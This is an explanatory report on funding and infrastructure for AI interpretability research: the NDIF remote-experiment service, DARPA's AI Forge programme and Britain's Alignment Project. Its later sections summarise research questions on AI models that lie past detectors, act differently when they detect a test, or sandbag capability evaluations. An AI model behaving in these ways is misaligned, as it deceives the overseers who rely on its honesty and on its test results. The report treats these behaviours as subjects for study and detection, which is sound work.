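Researchers use the facility through NNsight, a free software library written by the same team. It extends PyTorch, which most AI researchers already use. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues demonstrate it on a small version of Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters. They give the model the unfinished sentence "The truth is the" and look at how it completes the sentence when three particular neurons are strongly active.

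The researcher's laptop downloads an outline of the model from Hugging Face, a website that distributes open-weight models. The outline shows how the layers connect but leaves out the weights, so it is very small. She then writes a few lines of code that set neurons 394, 5490 and 8929 in one of the model's middle layers to 10 at the last word of the prompt, and save the model's output.

At this point nothing has run. NNsight has only recorded her instructions as an "intervention graph", a map of values and of the operations that use them. The model itself is also a graph, with a set of values V and a set of operations A. Her experiment adds its own values V′ and operations A′, and two kinds of links join the two graphs:

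- "Getters", G ⊆ V × A′, carry a value out of the model and into one of her operations.
- "Setters", S ⊆ V′ × A, carry one of her values back into an operation of the model.

The links must not form a loop. For instance, she can't use the activity in layer 20 to change layer 10 during the same pass through the model, because the activity in layer 20 depends on layer 10.

When she adds "remote=True", NNsight turns the graph into a text file and sends it to NDIF, where a server passes it to the GPUs that already hold the model. If the model is spread over several GPUs, each one gets the whole graph but applies it only to its own slice of the weights. The model processes the sentence as usual up to the chosen layer, where the new values replace the old ones, and then continues to the end. NDIF sends back only the results she marked for saving. In this example, activating the three neurons reverses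 the meaning of the output, so the model produces a word like "lie" instead of "truth".

A researcher who only wants to observe the model leaves out the setters. The same method lets her test more complicated changes or train a small extra component such as a probe. NDIF gives her the raw activity of the neurons, but she still has to interpret it. To repeat the Texas experiment on an open model, she would first have to find that model's features for Texas and California.

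### Why sharing a model saves money

On an ordinary university cluster, each researcher reserves her own GPUs and loads her own copy of the model. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues timed loading a model and running a standard experiment, activation patching, on powerful H100 GPUs. In activation patching, the researcher records a model's internal activity on one input and inserts part of it into the run on another, to find out which parts carry the information that matters. NNsight took about 6 seconds to load the 8-billion-parameter Llama model and about a third of a second to run the experiment on 32 sentences, so loading took about eighteen times as long as the experiment. Loading time grows almost in proportion to the size of the model.

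The researcher could keep the model loaded between experiments, but then expensive GPUs would sit idle while she studied her results. NDIF keeps one copy of each model loaded and runs everyone's experiments on it. If ten groups each set up their own copy of the largest Llama model, they would need at least 110 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each. If they shared one copy, they could manage with 11, as long as they didn't all need it at the same time.

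Researchers can safely share a copy of a model only if their experiments can't interfere with each other. Anthropic's internal system, Garçon, lets researchers run any code on a remote model, so each of them needs a separate copy. NDIF accepts only intervention graphs, which change the computation for a single run without changing the stored weights.

The team also compared NDIF with a reserved cluster on a family of models from 125 million to 66 billion parameters. NDIF already had the models loaded, so setup took almost no time. Sending the experiment over the network added about the same delay for every model. This delay outweighed the time saved on small models, but experiments on models with about 3 billion parameters or more ran faster on NDIF.

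Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues also compared NDIF, their own system, with Petals, in which volunteers' computers each hold a few layers of a large model. The two were about equally fast when the model simply processed text. NDIF was much faster when a researcher wanted to change something inside the model, because Petals had to send the internal activity to the researcher's computer and back. They measured time but not cost. Simple arithmetic is enough to infer that sharing saves money, but the amount depends on how busy the service is.

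### What NDIF offers in 2026

The service is open and free. NDIF's *Get Started* lists several sizes of Llama 3.1 along with DeepSeek-R1 models. A trial version of the website, NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI*, also shows OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20B, the older GPT-J-6B and an image generator, FLUX.1-Schnell. People can use Workbench to run experiments in a web browser without writing code.

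All the models named there came out before 2026, and Llama 3.1 dates from 2024. NDIF has made it much cheaper to study a large model, but the large models it offers are no longer the most capable. Researchers also cannot use it to examine the internals of a closed model such as Claude unless the developer chooses to run the same system, which Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues consider technically feasible.

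The team has tried to widen the choice of open models. In September 2025 NDIF recruited testers for a feature that would let users load almost any model from Hugging Face, and the trial website now advertises loading on demand. That includes "checkpoints", copies that developers saved partway through training, which can help researchers work out when a mechanism first appeared. If only one person wants a model, though, NDIF has to load it just for them, and most of the saving from sharing disappears.

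NDIF claims more than 100 universities and laboratories and more than 1,000 research citations. These numbers are hard to interpret because anyone can run NNsight on their own computer and cite it without using the shared facility. The studies themselves are better evidence of use. *NDIF: An Open Tool Ecosystem*, a conference abstract from Northeastern, mentions work on how models represent concepts in several languages, how they process sentences, and whether they can track what other people believe. It also invites neuroscientists to use NDIF because they can record and disturb every part of an artificial network, which they can't do with a living brain. The abstract still relies on the survey of 184 papers from 2024 to show that researchers neglect capable models, so it can't show whether NDIF has changed that.

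Researchers outside the United States have less access to NDIF. *The Fabric* states that anyone in the world may use the NNsight software on their own hardware, but that the NSF-funded computers are for users with a US affiliation or a US collaborator. NDIF's *Get Started* page describes all the models as "open for public use", but the stricter rule is more specific and fits NSF's stated aim of giving access to US researchers. ACCESS, the programme through which researchers apply for time on many US academic supercomputers, similarly generally requires a project's leader to be based in the United States. A foreign group would be wise to find a US collaborator before planning a project around NDIF.

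For some models, the developer also controls who can use them through NDIF. Before sending an experiment, a user must download the model's outline from Hugging Face, where the developer can deny access even to someone who meets NSF's conditions.

### Companies and private donors

NDIF also draws on the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), NSF's broadest partnership with industry in AI. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* lists 13 federal agencies and 28 private contributors as partners, and says the programme has supported more than 600 research teams and 6,000 students since 2024. It gives no dollar value for the companies' contributions, so readers can't use it to calculate how much private support each public dollar attracted.

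Very little of this necessarily supports interpretability research. Of the five example projects NSF describes, only NDIF is about looking inside models. The others are on farm pests, cancer treatment, the security of coding assistants, and knots. A company that donates to NAIRR supports AI research in general, and would need a narrower agreement to fund interpretability specifically.

NSF paid for NDIF, and private donors helped to pay some of the researchers who built and used it. HigherGov lists no money from outside the federal government in the award itself. But in their paper's acknowledgements, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues thank Open Philanthropy, a large philanthropic funder, for supporting six of them, including Bau. Another author had money from Manifund, a platform through which individual donors make grants, and another held a Zuckerman postdoctoral fellowship. Funders choose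 separately in this kind of co-funding, so they need no joint programme or shared selection committee, but the full cost of the research is hard to add up.

### Money still to come

NSF doesn't always commit all of an award at the start. It has committed all $270,000 of Sabatti's grant, but only $418,410 (70%) of Ding's. The account codes for Ding's award at Tulane suggest that the rest will come from NSF's 2029 and 2030 budgets. For NDIF, NSF had committed $6.19 million of the announced $9 million by August 2025, up from $1.6 million at the start. Congress sets NSF's budget each year, so a cut could still affect the uncommitted part of an award that NSF has already approved. Sabatti's grant is safer from such cuts than the two larger awards.

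NDIF also needs a plan for after April 2028. The software would remain available because the team has published the code for both NNsight and the NDIF server, and any institution with enough GPUs could set up its own version. The service also depends on engineers, who need salaries and are harder to replace than the software.

NAIRR may be able to help with the computing. Granted's *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent* (2026), an article on a commercial site for grant applicants, reports that on 1 September 2026 NSF announced a five-year, $35 million agreement to continue NAIRR. That is $7 million a year to serve every field of science across the country, while NDIF alone costs about $2.25 million a year. Doctoral students have the most reason to want to know early what will happen after NDIF's award ends. An American doctorate often takes five years or more, so a student who starts one based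 on NDIF in autumn 2026 will probably still be working on it when the award runs out.

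## AI Forge, the US programme of one-year university projects

AI Forge is a US government programme that funds one-year university projects to make AI reliable enough for defence and intelligence work. DARPA and NSF developed it with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office that tests AI models. Government agencies and AI companies agreed on the research problems, and the sponsors want to give the teams models and computing power that a university could not afford.

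### From the AI Action Plan to the first call

The programme goes back to a sentence in the AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025. DARPA's *AI Forge*, a report from June 2026, quotes the sentence. The AI Action Plan called for a technology programme, led by DARPA in collaboration with CAISI and NSF, on interpretability, AI control (keeping a system to what its operators intend) and adversarial robustness (withstanding deliberate attack). The sentence includes no budget or deadline.

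In January 2026 DARPA held a workshop with eight unnamed "leading frontier AI companies" and the chief AI officers of more than fifteen defence and intelligence agencies. They and other officials agreed on the problems that became the report's fifteen challenges, five for each subject. DARPA also consulted the people who wrote the Action Plan.

DARPA published the report on 1 June 2026, along with a *Request for Information* (2026) addressed to US universities. DARPA gave them three weeks to describe their AI research. It also asked whether they could handle classified work and whether they had ever signed a government subcontract within 30 days of being chosen.

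DARPA received nearly 130 responses, which it takes as confirmation of an "urgent, nationwide demand". The responses are weak evidence of such demand, because they were at most eight pages long and did not commit the universities to anything. The range of universities is more informative. *About AI Forge*, by GovSignals, the company that runs the programme's website, listed 129 institutions in August 2026. The list included all seven universities that had led teams in DARPA's earlier explainable AI programme, as well as Central Connecticut State University and the military academy at West Point, but not Stanford or Princeton.

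The budget became public later. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Plans Research Talent Exchange With DOE’s Genesis Mission*, a trade-press article on an October 2026 Defense Department announcement, describes AI Forge as a $40 million initiative but doesn't specify the period the money covers. At the first round's limit of $1.5 million per project, $40 million would pay for at most 26 projects across all the research areas, if almost none of it went to administration or computing. DARPA expects to make "several" awards a year.

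### The five interpretability challenges

For AI Forge, DARPA defines interpretability broadly, as making the behaviour, decisions and impacts of AI systems understandable to people. It wants "operational interpretability", meaning explanations that a particular user can act on and that researchers test on realistic military or intelligence tasks.

The first challenge is to scale up causal interpretability. According to DARPA, many current methods show only that a pattern inside a model correlates with a decision, not that it causes the decision. Suppose a model labels a vehicle in a satellite image as a missile launcher, and a researcher finds that an internal pattern for camouflage netting is active whenever the model uses this label. The model may be relying on the netting, or it may be relying on the vehicle's shape, with the netting pattern active only because launchers are usually under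 nets.

To find out, she suppresses the netting pattern and runs the same image again. The label will disappear if the model depended on that pattern, and stay if it had another way to reach its decision. She can also add the pattern to an image of an ordinary lorry and see whether the model now labels it a launcher. Lindsey and colleagues used the same logic when they replaced Texas with California. The answer matters to an analyst because a model that relies on netting will tend to miss launchers parked in the open and raise false alarms over covered tractors.

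DARPA wants to know which internal mechanisms cause a decision, how those mechanisms will behave under stress, and how they change while the system is running. Existing experiments mostly address the first question, on a few inputs at a time. Behaviour under stress is harder to establish, since the mechanism behind a model's decisions on clear images may not be the one it uses in fog. DeepMind ran into this problem when studying a 70-billion-parameter model. Changes during operation are harder still to establish, because an AI agent (a system that carries out multi-step tasks by itself) collects instructions and memories as it works, and any of them may alter the basis of its next decision.

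The challenge's title includes "predictive diagnostics", which a funder can check. A team can state in advance which inputs a model will get wrong, and someone else can test the model on them. This is a much better milestone than whether an explanation is complete. It would still be hard to reach in a one-year project, since Lindsey and colleagues' method fell short on most prompts, and an operator needs an explanation of whatever the system has just done. DARPA mentions a second use for causal tools, extracting new concepts from models trained on scientific data, much as researchers have already done with a chess program.

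The second challenge concerns systems that fail only after many steps and whose internals the investigator can't see. For example, an agent that orders spare parts might misread a quantity on its tenth step and run out of money on its four-hundredth. An investigator could correct the tenth step and rerun the task, but the agent may make different choices, and prices may have changed. DARPA wants tools that monitor such systems continuously, keep records others can verify, and trace a failure to its cause in a way others can test. University teams could do this work on closed commercial models because it doesn't require the weights.

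The third challenge is to automate explanations, which an expert usually has to produce by hand today. The automated systems would have to suit different users and cover images, audio and other sensor data as well as text. DARPA warns that automation could produce "fluent but unfaithful narratives" and lead people to trust a system too much, so it wants continuous checks on whether the explanations are true. In 2016, DARPA was still open to such narratives.

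For the fourth challenge, teams would explain why an agent took a whole sequence of actions. They would have to follow how it formed a goal, made a plan, used its tools and updated its memory. DARPA suggests looking for behavioural "fingerprints" of common failures, or tracing odd behaviour to a particular stage of training. The work overlaps with the second challenge, but here teams would also try to reconstruct the agent's internal state.

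The fifth challenge, which has the least to do with interpretability, is how people can judge scientific work done by an AI system that knows more than they do. People can check some results directly, such as proofs and computer code, but others depend on judgement or on evidence that will take years to arrive. DARPA wants better ways to combine expert opinion with automated judges, tests of whether those judges are reliable, and a record of the evidence behind each result.

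### From abstract to demonstration

A university has to join the AI Forge forum before it can compete. According to GovSignals' *AI Forge*, it doesn't need an existing federal contract to join. Riverside Research, which administers the competition, then sends members the call for proposals. Each university may submit one abstract of up to five pages, on a single challenge. The team attaches CVs, an estimate of the resources it needs, a list of any existing intellectual property it plans to use, and a letter of endorsement from the university's administration.

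Riverside Research passes the abstracts to a Governing Council, which invites some teams to present their ideas at a Pitch Day. These teams are strongly encouraged to attend in person, generally at their universities' expense, but can take part by video. The Council then chooses the winners. GovSignals does not list the Council's members, so it is unclear whether the companies have a vote.

The winners negotiate a subcontract with Riverside Research. This step is the most likely to cause delays, because university lawyers often want to examine terms on publication and intellectual property. DARPA evidently expected delays, since it asked universities in June which terms usually held them up. Once the subcontract is in place, each team has twelve months to do the work, which DARPA calls a "Project Venture", and then demonstrates the results to the Council.

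The explainable AI teams faced an outside evaluation every year. AI Forge's published procedure includes only a final demonstration and mentions no outside evaluator. The Council, which chose the projects, will also be the first to judge their results. A separate evaluator would be especially useful for the third challenge, where a polished demonstration could itself give a fluent but unfaithful account.

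Riverside Research plans a new call about every six months. Teams that lose can revise their ideas and resubmit them if they still fit the current challenges.

### The terms of an award

Several terms changed between DARPA's June announcement and the rules for the first round.

| Term | DARPA's announcement, June 2026 | First-round rules, as listed by GovSignals |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | $750,000 to $3 million or more | Up to $1.5 million, including staff and overheads |
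| Duration | Up to one year | 12 months |
| Computing | No separate rule | In the cloud, outside the main budget |
| Licence | Open-source, for example the MIT License | Apache 2.0, or an equivalent that the government approves |
| Citizenship | Key staff expected to be US citizens or permanent residents | Lead and co-lead investigators must be US citizens or permanent residents |

The lead investigator must spend at least 20% of her time (one day a week) on the project. Co-leads have no minimum, though reviewers will consider whether the team as a whole has enough time. The budget can pay for professors' salaries and relief from teaching, postdoctoral researchers, students' stipends and tuition, travel and subcontractors. Other universities and companies may join as partners, but national laboratories may not.

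Each team lists the computing or model credits it needs separately and explains why it needs them. The credits have no fixed limit and are added to the award. Otherwise, a project on large models could spend much of its budget on GPUs. An AI Forge award is $1.5 million a year, about the same as the average explainable AI team's annual funding.

The open-source licence lets anyone use, change and sell the software a team delivers. Apache 2.0 also gives users rights to any contributors' patents that the software relies on, which the MIT License doesn't expressly do. DARPA told universities not to respond if they could not accept shared intellectual property. It wants industry and government agencies to adopt the results quickly, which is easier when the software is free and the patent rights are clear.

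### What companies give and gain

In DARPA's launch announcement, *AI Forge* (2026), programme manager Matthew Marge says he wants both companies and universities involved because some research is hard for either to do alone. Companies have the largest models and the most computing power, while universities do fundamental research and train future staff.

The companies have already helped to define the problems, and the forum is meant to draw on their models, computing and expertise. The sponsors have not published how much the companies will contribute, or made clear whether companies will donate the computing or the government will buy it. In Britain, by comparison, companies have put money into a public fund for alignment research.

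The kind of access teams will get is also unclear. Credits for a closed model would be enough for the second challenge, which is about systems that investigators can see only from outside. For the first, a team would need either special access from the company or an open-weight model running on rented GPUs. If most teams use open-weight models, AI Forge will have solved the cost problem without giving academics access to the internals of the most capable closed models.

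DARPA advertises several benefits to companies. They can "expand national security credibility", align themselves with US policy, and help shape how the government will verify AI systems. In DARPA's view, the main benefit is that they can draw on university talent to solve pre-competitive problems. Companies can then use the resulting software for free. DARPA also told universities that it would show their responses to the companies' national security representatives once those companies joined the forum. This would give the companies a useful survey of who has what expertise in American universities.

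The part about verification deserves some suspicion because companies that want to sell AI to the Defense Department would help design the methods the department uses to check their products. Excluding them would be foolish, since they know the systems best, but the government will need its own experts to check what they propose.

### One year or five

The sponsors are moving quickly mainly because the field changes so fast. They plan to revise the challenges every six months, and DARPA describes the projects as "high-risk, high-reward". Before the Action Plan came out, the Federation of American Scientists made a similar argument in *Emerging Technology*, a proposal on AI assurance and security, warning that traditional bureaucratic processes could leave federal work "perpetually behind the curve".

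The explainable AI programme is an argument for one-year projects, because they would have let DARPA turn to language models sooner. But professors on long NSF grants are also free to change direction.

Short awards are a problem mainly for training. Sabatti's NSF grant provides about $90,000 a year per doctoral student. At that rate, $1.5 million would fund three students through five-year doctorates, with some money left over. If the money had to be spent within twelve months, it would fund sixteen students, but hardly any professor could recruit that many, teach them the field and find them other funding a year later. Most of the money will therefore probably go to people who are already trained, such as postdoctoral researchers and students partway through their doctorates. Groups new to interpretability would also be at a disadvantage, because they would spend much of the year hiring,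 while established groups could start at once.

One-year projects are hard to reconcile with the sponsors' hope of building a "durable research ecosystem". A professor could win one award after another, but the published rules don't provide for renewals. The next set of challenges may also leave out her subject, so she can't responsibly promise a new student five years of work.

The Defense Department also funds much longer projects. *UMD Researcher Helps Lay the Mathematical Foundation* (Ventsias, 2026) describes a five-year, $7.5 million award to researchers at five universities, led by Rutgers, who want to combine machine learning with logical rules and make AI more transparent. The whole group will receive an average of $1.5 million a year, the same as the limit for a single AI Forge project. The University of Maryland will get up to $1.4 million over the five years, enough to plan for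 a student's entire doctorate. One-year projects make more sense alongside awards like this, which can train people who then work on AI Forge projects.

### One abstract per university

DARPA accepted only one response per university to its June call "to ensure administrative clarity". GovSignals gives no reason for the later limit of one abstract per university, but the limit clearly keeps the number of proposals manageable. The forum has about 130 universities, so the Council will receive at most about 130 abstracts.

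The limit of one abstract per university helps small universities, because the University of Central Arkansas can enter as many as Carnegie Mellon, which has far more AI researchers. This may broaden political support for the programme. But the limit can also exclude some of the best projects, since Carnegie Mellon's second-best idea may be better than the best idea at many other universities.

The limit of one abstract per university also moves part of the selection onto campus. An interpretability team has to compete with colleagues in AI control and adversarial robustness for its university's only place, and the people who decide may be administrators with no background in any of these subjects. Universities had already set up central processes for the June call. The University of Colorado's research office used a notice, *NSF-DARPA Request for Information*, to ask staff for details of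 their expertise and facilities so that it could write the university's response. If several abstracts arrive from the same university, Riverside Research evaluates only the first one that meets the rules, so a badly organised university could be represented by its fastest team.

Researchers can partly get round the limit by joining another university's project as co-leads or subcontractors. This doesn't use up their own university's entry, and they can do it on as many abstracts as they like. A strong group that its own university doesn't select can therefore look for a partner elsewhere. This favours well-connected professors, but it could also bring experienced researchers into projects at universities that have few of their own.

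### Limits on foreign researchers

Only US citizens and permanent residents can lead or co-lead a project. Other foreign researchers may take part, and someone on an H-1B work visa can be a project's technical lead. For each foreign participant, including permanent residents, the team must submit a written justification, and the participant must complete a separate form and upload two identification documents. Foreign participants need approval before they take part in the pitch phase.

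DARPA gave no reason for the citizenship rule when it announced it in June. Emil Michael, the Defense Department's research chief, spoke more generally in October of "ruthlessly securing taxpayer-funded research from foreign exploitation", MeriTalk reported. That reason fits AI Forge poorly, because the projects are fundamental research and their software will be open source. A laboratory in Beijing will be able to download it. The rule makes more sense as a way to protect what the teams may learn, such as how a company's unreleased model works or what worries an intelligence agency. But DARPA has not made that argument, and it would apply to everyone on the team, not only the people in charge.

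The rule probably excludes some good project leaders, because US computer science depends heavily on researchers from abroad and a newly hired foreign professor may wait years for permanent residence. The approval paperwork may also take up much of a one-year project for a foreign student who joins late. The explainable AI programme, by contrast, was open to foreign universities.

### Who set the questions

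NSF and DARPA justify the choice of problems by arguing that many of the AI problems most important to national security remain underexplored because they have no immediate commercial use. The agencies know what they need, and the companies know what their models can do. DARPA hopes that paying for the uncertain early stage will persuade the companies to invest in these problems later.

Asking companies to help identify the research they neglect is a little odd. They can say truthfully what they are not working on, but they have less reason to suggest research that might embarrass them, such as an independent test of whether their published explanations of their own models are correct. None of the five challenges is specifically about such a test, although a good method for the first could be used for one. The second challenge is some evidence that companies did not steer the list in their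 own favour, because tools that trace failures without access to a model's internals would help customers and investigators hold companies to account.

DARPA mentions companies and officials, but no university researchers, in its descriptions of the January workshop. Universities joined afterwards, and the June call asked them to rank the three research areas and explain their interest, without inviting them to propose others. Teams can choose their methods, and the challenges are broad enough to allow a wide range of work. However, a researcher who thinks the field has asked the wrong question about, for example, agents would do better to apply to NSF for an ordinary grant.

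### Revised challenges, and no announced winners

By late August 2026 the first round had closed to applications, and GovSignals listed no active projects or published results. DARPA's programme page listed no winners on 24 October, and there was no public list of awards as of 25 November, the date of the latest page on the programme. The Council may have chosen teams that were still negotiating their subcontracts. Twelve-month projects that began that autumn would not finish until late 2027, so nobody can yet judge AI Forge by its research.

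However, the sponsors have revised the challenges, as they said they would. GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* lists nine challenges for the second round, down from fifteen. Two of these now concern interpretability. One is to predict emerging failures early enough to act, and the other is to find out what caused a failure and how to correct it. Automated explanation and the interpretability of agents no longer have their own challenges, though a team could presumably work on either under the new ones. Checking scientific work that exceeds human expertise has moved to a new fourth research area, AI assurance, where it fits better.

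The new list favours teams that can give a warning or a diagnosis over teams that want to understand a model for its own sake. A professor who spent the summer preparing an unsuccessful abstract on automated explanations would now have to present the same work as a way of predicting failures. She would also have had trouble planning her next attempt, because on 25 November the website still listed the schedule as due to be published on 23 October.

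## Two British funds for alignment and explainable AI

Only US universities can run AI Forge projects, but Britain's Alignment Project funds researchers in many countries. The UK AI Security Institute, a research body inside the British government, opened the fund in July 2025. Alignment research is work on making AI systems do what people intend, and interpretability is one of the approaches the institute supports. In August 2026 the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a public funder of university research, offered money specifically for explainable AI. With few exceptions, that money is for researchers at British institutions.

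### From £15 million to £27 million

The Alignment Project started with over £15 million. The UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* lists its first backers, including the Canadian AI Safety Institute, the philanthropic funder Schmidt Sciences, Amazon Web Services (Amazon's cloud-computing business) and Anthropic. In February 2026 OpenAI, Microsoft, the Australian government's AI safety institute and several smaller donors and investors joined, adding £12 million for a total of £27 million.

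The UK AI Security Institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60, at most 7.5% of all applications. Nearly all the unsuccessful applications were rejected before the shortlist, and 59% of those shortlisted received a grant. GovConExec, a US trade publication, reported that the funded projects were in eight countries.

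In that first stage, applicants described the problem in up to 500 words, their deliverables and timetable in another 500, and the budget in 200. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* gave a deadline of 10 September 2025 and a results date of 17 September. If the institute kept to those dates, reviewers had a week to read up to 960,000 words. The institute had invited people new to alignment to apply, and their ideas are the most likely to suffer from a hurried reading. It gave rejected teams no individual feedback.

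If the 60 projects shared the full £27 million, the average award was £450,000, but this may be too high. In February the UK AI Security Institute described the £27 million as the total available and was planning another round, so it may have been holding some money back. By August 2026, however, the institute's *The Alignment Project* reported that all of it had been awarded in the first round. If the projects had shared only the original £15 million, the average would have been £250,000.

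### The interpretability questions

The UK AI Security Institute gave applicants a long list of research questions, arranged by discipline. Its *Interpretability* covers four problems and separates questions that other researchers have already worked on from those where the institute knows of no earlier work. This helps newcomers, who might otherwise spend months finding out which questions have been studied.

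The first problem is lie detection. Researchers have already trained linear probes to detect, from a model's internal activity, when it is stating something false, but it is hard to know what such a probe has learned. A probe meant to track what the model treats as true may instead track what the user believes. If the model has picked up from the conversation that the user thinks Sydney is the capital of Australia, such a probe would flag the correct answer, "Canberra", as false.

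The institute also asks what happens when a company trains a model against a lie detector. Each time the detector goes off, training adjusts the model to trigger it less often. The model may become more honest, or it may tell the same lies in a form the detector misses. A company could cause this by accident if information from the detector leaked into training.

Another group of questions is about whether today's methods will work on future models. The institute wanted more efficient sparse autoencoders and fixes for their known faults, such as "holes", where a feature that seems to stand for a concept stays inactive on some examples of it. It asked for this a few months after Google DeepMind's team had given these tools lower priority. Funders can reasonably disagree with DeepMind, but applicants proposing work on autoencoders needed a good answer to its results.

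Some future models may also do much of their reasoning without putting it into words. Researchers usually work out what a feature means by looking at the words that activate it, so they would need a new way to label features in such a model. The institute suggested practising on chess programs and biological models, which may already use concepts that people don't have.

The third problem is how to use access to a model's internals to change its behaviour. Anthropic did this when it subtracted the pattern associated with Claude detecting that it was being tested. The institute proposed a less invasive alternative, in which researchers look for a way to reword the test that keeps its meaning but activates the pattern as little as possible. They would then be testing the model in its normal state. Other questions concern "sandbagging", when a model deliberately does badly on a test of its abilities,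 and whether changing its internal activity could reveal what it can do.

The last problem is to find the situations in which a model would behave maliciously. Testers who try one prompt after another may never find one that triggers the behaviour. The institute asks whether they could start from an internal pattern linked to the behaviour and work backwards to a prompt that activates it. Developers could then train the model on such prompts before release. This is the most speculative of the four problems, since it assumes that the model contains enough information to reconstruct the situation.

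### Some of the funded projects

The institute's announcement doesn't give the number of interpretability projects among the 60. One project that clearly matches the institute's questions is at the ELLIS Institute Tübingen, a German AI research centre. Its *ELLIS Institute PIs supported by UK government to research AI safety* (2026) describes a grant that pays five researchers to work full time for two years on models' ability to detect when someone is testing them. Sahar Abdelnabi, one of the three principal investigators, had already published a 2025 paper on this, which the British institute's list of questions cites several times. The grant therefore expands an existing line of research, which makes useful results more likely but does less to broaden the range of people in the field.

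LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system called Scientist AI. One component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning, and the system tracks where its information came from and how far to trust it. The written exchange helps only if it accurately records what the components compute.

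At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are studying the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights during training. With current optimisers, nobody can predict which of many possible models training will produce. Their method, Energy Conserving Descent, follows a known probability distribution, so they hope to predict the outcome and steer it. They still have to show that it works at a meaningful scale. The work is related to interpretability but differs in its goal, which is to make a model predictable before it is trained.

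Economists at Yale and MIT have a grant to study the rules and incentives around AI systems, which has little to do with how those systems work internally. The institute chose the LawZero, Stanford and economics projects to show the fund's range, so readers can't judge from them how common each subject is among the grants. The announcements describe plans, and it is too early for results. The Tübingen project, for example, will run until about 2028.

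### Grants with milestones

The institute offered between £50,000 and £1 million per project, with more in exceptional cases, and recommended that most projects last 6 to 24 months. It calls the awards grants, but they have some features of a contract. The institute normally pays monthly in arrears, after the team has reported on its milestones, according to *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (UK AI Security Institute, 2025). Teams typically also have a monthly call with a "research sponsor" from the institute.

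Payment in arrears is a nuisance for a large university but a serious problem for a small non-profit, which has to pay salaries before the money arrives. The institute may make one advance payment if a team needs it. The funding agreement ends if the lead researcher moves to another university.

The fund pays 100% of eligible costs, including computing and a limited share of overheads. It doesn't pay for training, because the institute expects teams to have the necessary skills already. A doctoral student can work on a project, but the grant won't cover a whole four-year doctorate. Students can't lead a project unless the university employs them.

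The institute otherwise set few limits on who could apply. It had no nationality rule, and a university could submit any number of applications, whereas under AI Forge two interpretability teams at the same university would have to compete for a single place. Independent researchers could apply too, and the institute would usually find an organisation to receive the money for them. Companies could apply for venture capital, which is money an investor provides in return for part of the company.

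### Money from governments, charities and companies

OpenAI contributed £5.6 million ($7.5 million), about a fifth of the £27 million. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* (2026) quotes the company's view that no single organisation can make advanced AI safe. Amazon Web Services offered up to £5 million in computing credits, and the government has not made clear whether the £27 million includes them. Like other gifts of credits, they may cost Amazon much less than their stated value.

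The official announcements name Anthropic and Microsoft as backers but give no sums for either. Capacity's trade press article *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026) describes Microsoft's part only as "further support". It also connects the gifts with "digital sovereignty", the question of how far Britain should depend on foreign companies for its technology.

The backers seem to keep at least some of their money separate. The British government's science department funds the Tübingen researchers, while CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, funds the Canadian winners. This allows Canada to support its own researchers through a British competition. Brooks (2026) reports in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* that four Canadian projects will each receive up to $165,000 a year. Amii, an AI institute in Alberta, has two of the four (Amii, 2026).

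Pooling money this way saves applicants work, because they can write one proposal for many funders. It also makes the fund's money harder for outsiders to track, because the published total doesn't separate public from private contributions.

### Companies paying for research on their own products

OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft sell the kind of system that these researchers study. A university team might find that a company's lie detector fails, or that its model behaves well only when it detects a test. Either result could drive customers away. A company that helps fund the research might therefore want to prevent such a project or keep its findings private.

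OpenAI had little chance to influence the first round. Applications closed in September 2025, and the institute planned to decide by 19 November, three months before it announced OpenAI's contribution. Private talks may have begun earlier, but the research questions were already public. Particle News' *OpenAI and Microsoft back UK Alignment Project*, a news summary, reports that OpenAI said its money would not affect the choice of projects and would only increase the number of approved teams. Renaissance Philanthropy, a non-profit, administers the gift, which would pay for about twelve projects at an average of £450,000 each.

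Anthropic and Amazon backed the fund from the start, so in their case the selection procedure has to guard against conflicts of interest. The institute's research sponsors assess the short applications on relevance, originality, feasibility, practical use and the team's ability to deliver. They then spend three or four weeks helping the shortlisted teams improve their proposals. They take no further part in the assessment, because they might favour the teams they helped. A separate panel reviews the full proposals, and a selection board decides. The institute considers conflicts of interest from the first stage.

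This protection has a large gap, because the institute's guidance allows each funder to "review and score applications according to their own criteria". The Canadian funder may need to do this to check that it is paying for Canadian research, and an investor will want to examine a company before buying part of it. But the wording also covers Anthropic, and the guidance doesn't specify how much a funder's score counts.

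The rules on publication are also loose. When applicants asked whether funders had to approve their papers, the institute said it would decide on any restrictions case by case, depending on who was paying. DARPA was clearer with its explainable AI teams, who could expect to publish without approval. Researchers on the Alignment Project keep their intellectual property but must give the project a free worldwide licence that it can pass on to others. Unlike AI Forge, the guidance doesn't require them to release their software to everyone.

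Conflicts of interest can also involve nonprofits. Bengio sits on the fund's advisory board, and his nonprofit, LawZero, won a grant. The UK AI Security Institute says the advisers guide the fund's direction and research focus, which is different from choosing projects. The field is also so small that the fund would lose many of its best advisers if their organisations could never apply. The institute could still reassure people by publishing its rule for such cases.

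A researcher who wants more credits, early access to a model or a job at Anthropic may avoid questions that could embarrass the company, even if nobody asks her to, and no selection procedure can prevent this. Government grants reduce this pressure only if they are large and regular enough that she can do without the company.

A reader might fairly conclude that OpenAI's twelve projects are worth having, provided that the company stays out of the results. The safeguards seem adequate for OpenAI's role in choosing the first projects, but they are weaker on what happens after a team finds something unwelcome. A rule that no funder may block or delay a paper, except briefly to fix a security flaw, would do much to close this gap.

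### No second round in 2026

In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced that applications for another round would open in the summer. In March, its *Our priority research areas* gave the same date. But by mid-August the institute stated on its website that applications were closed and that a similar programme in 2026 was unlikely, although it expected to offer other academic grants.

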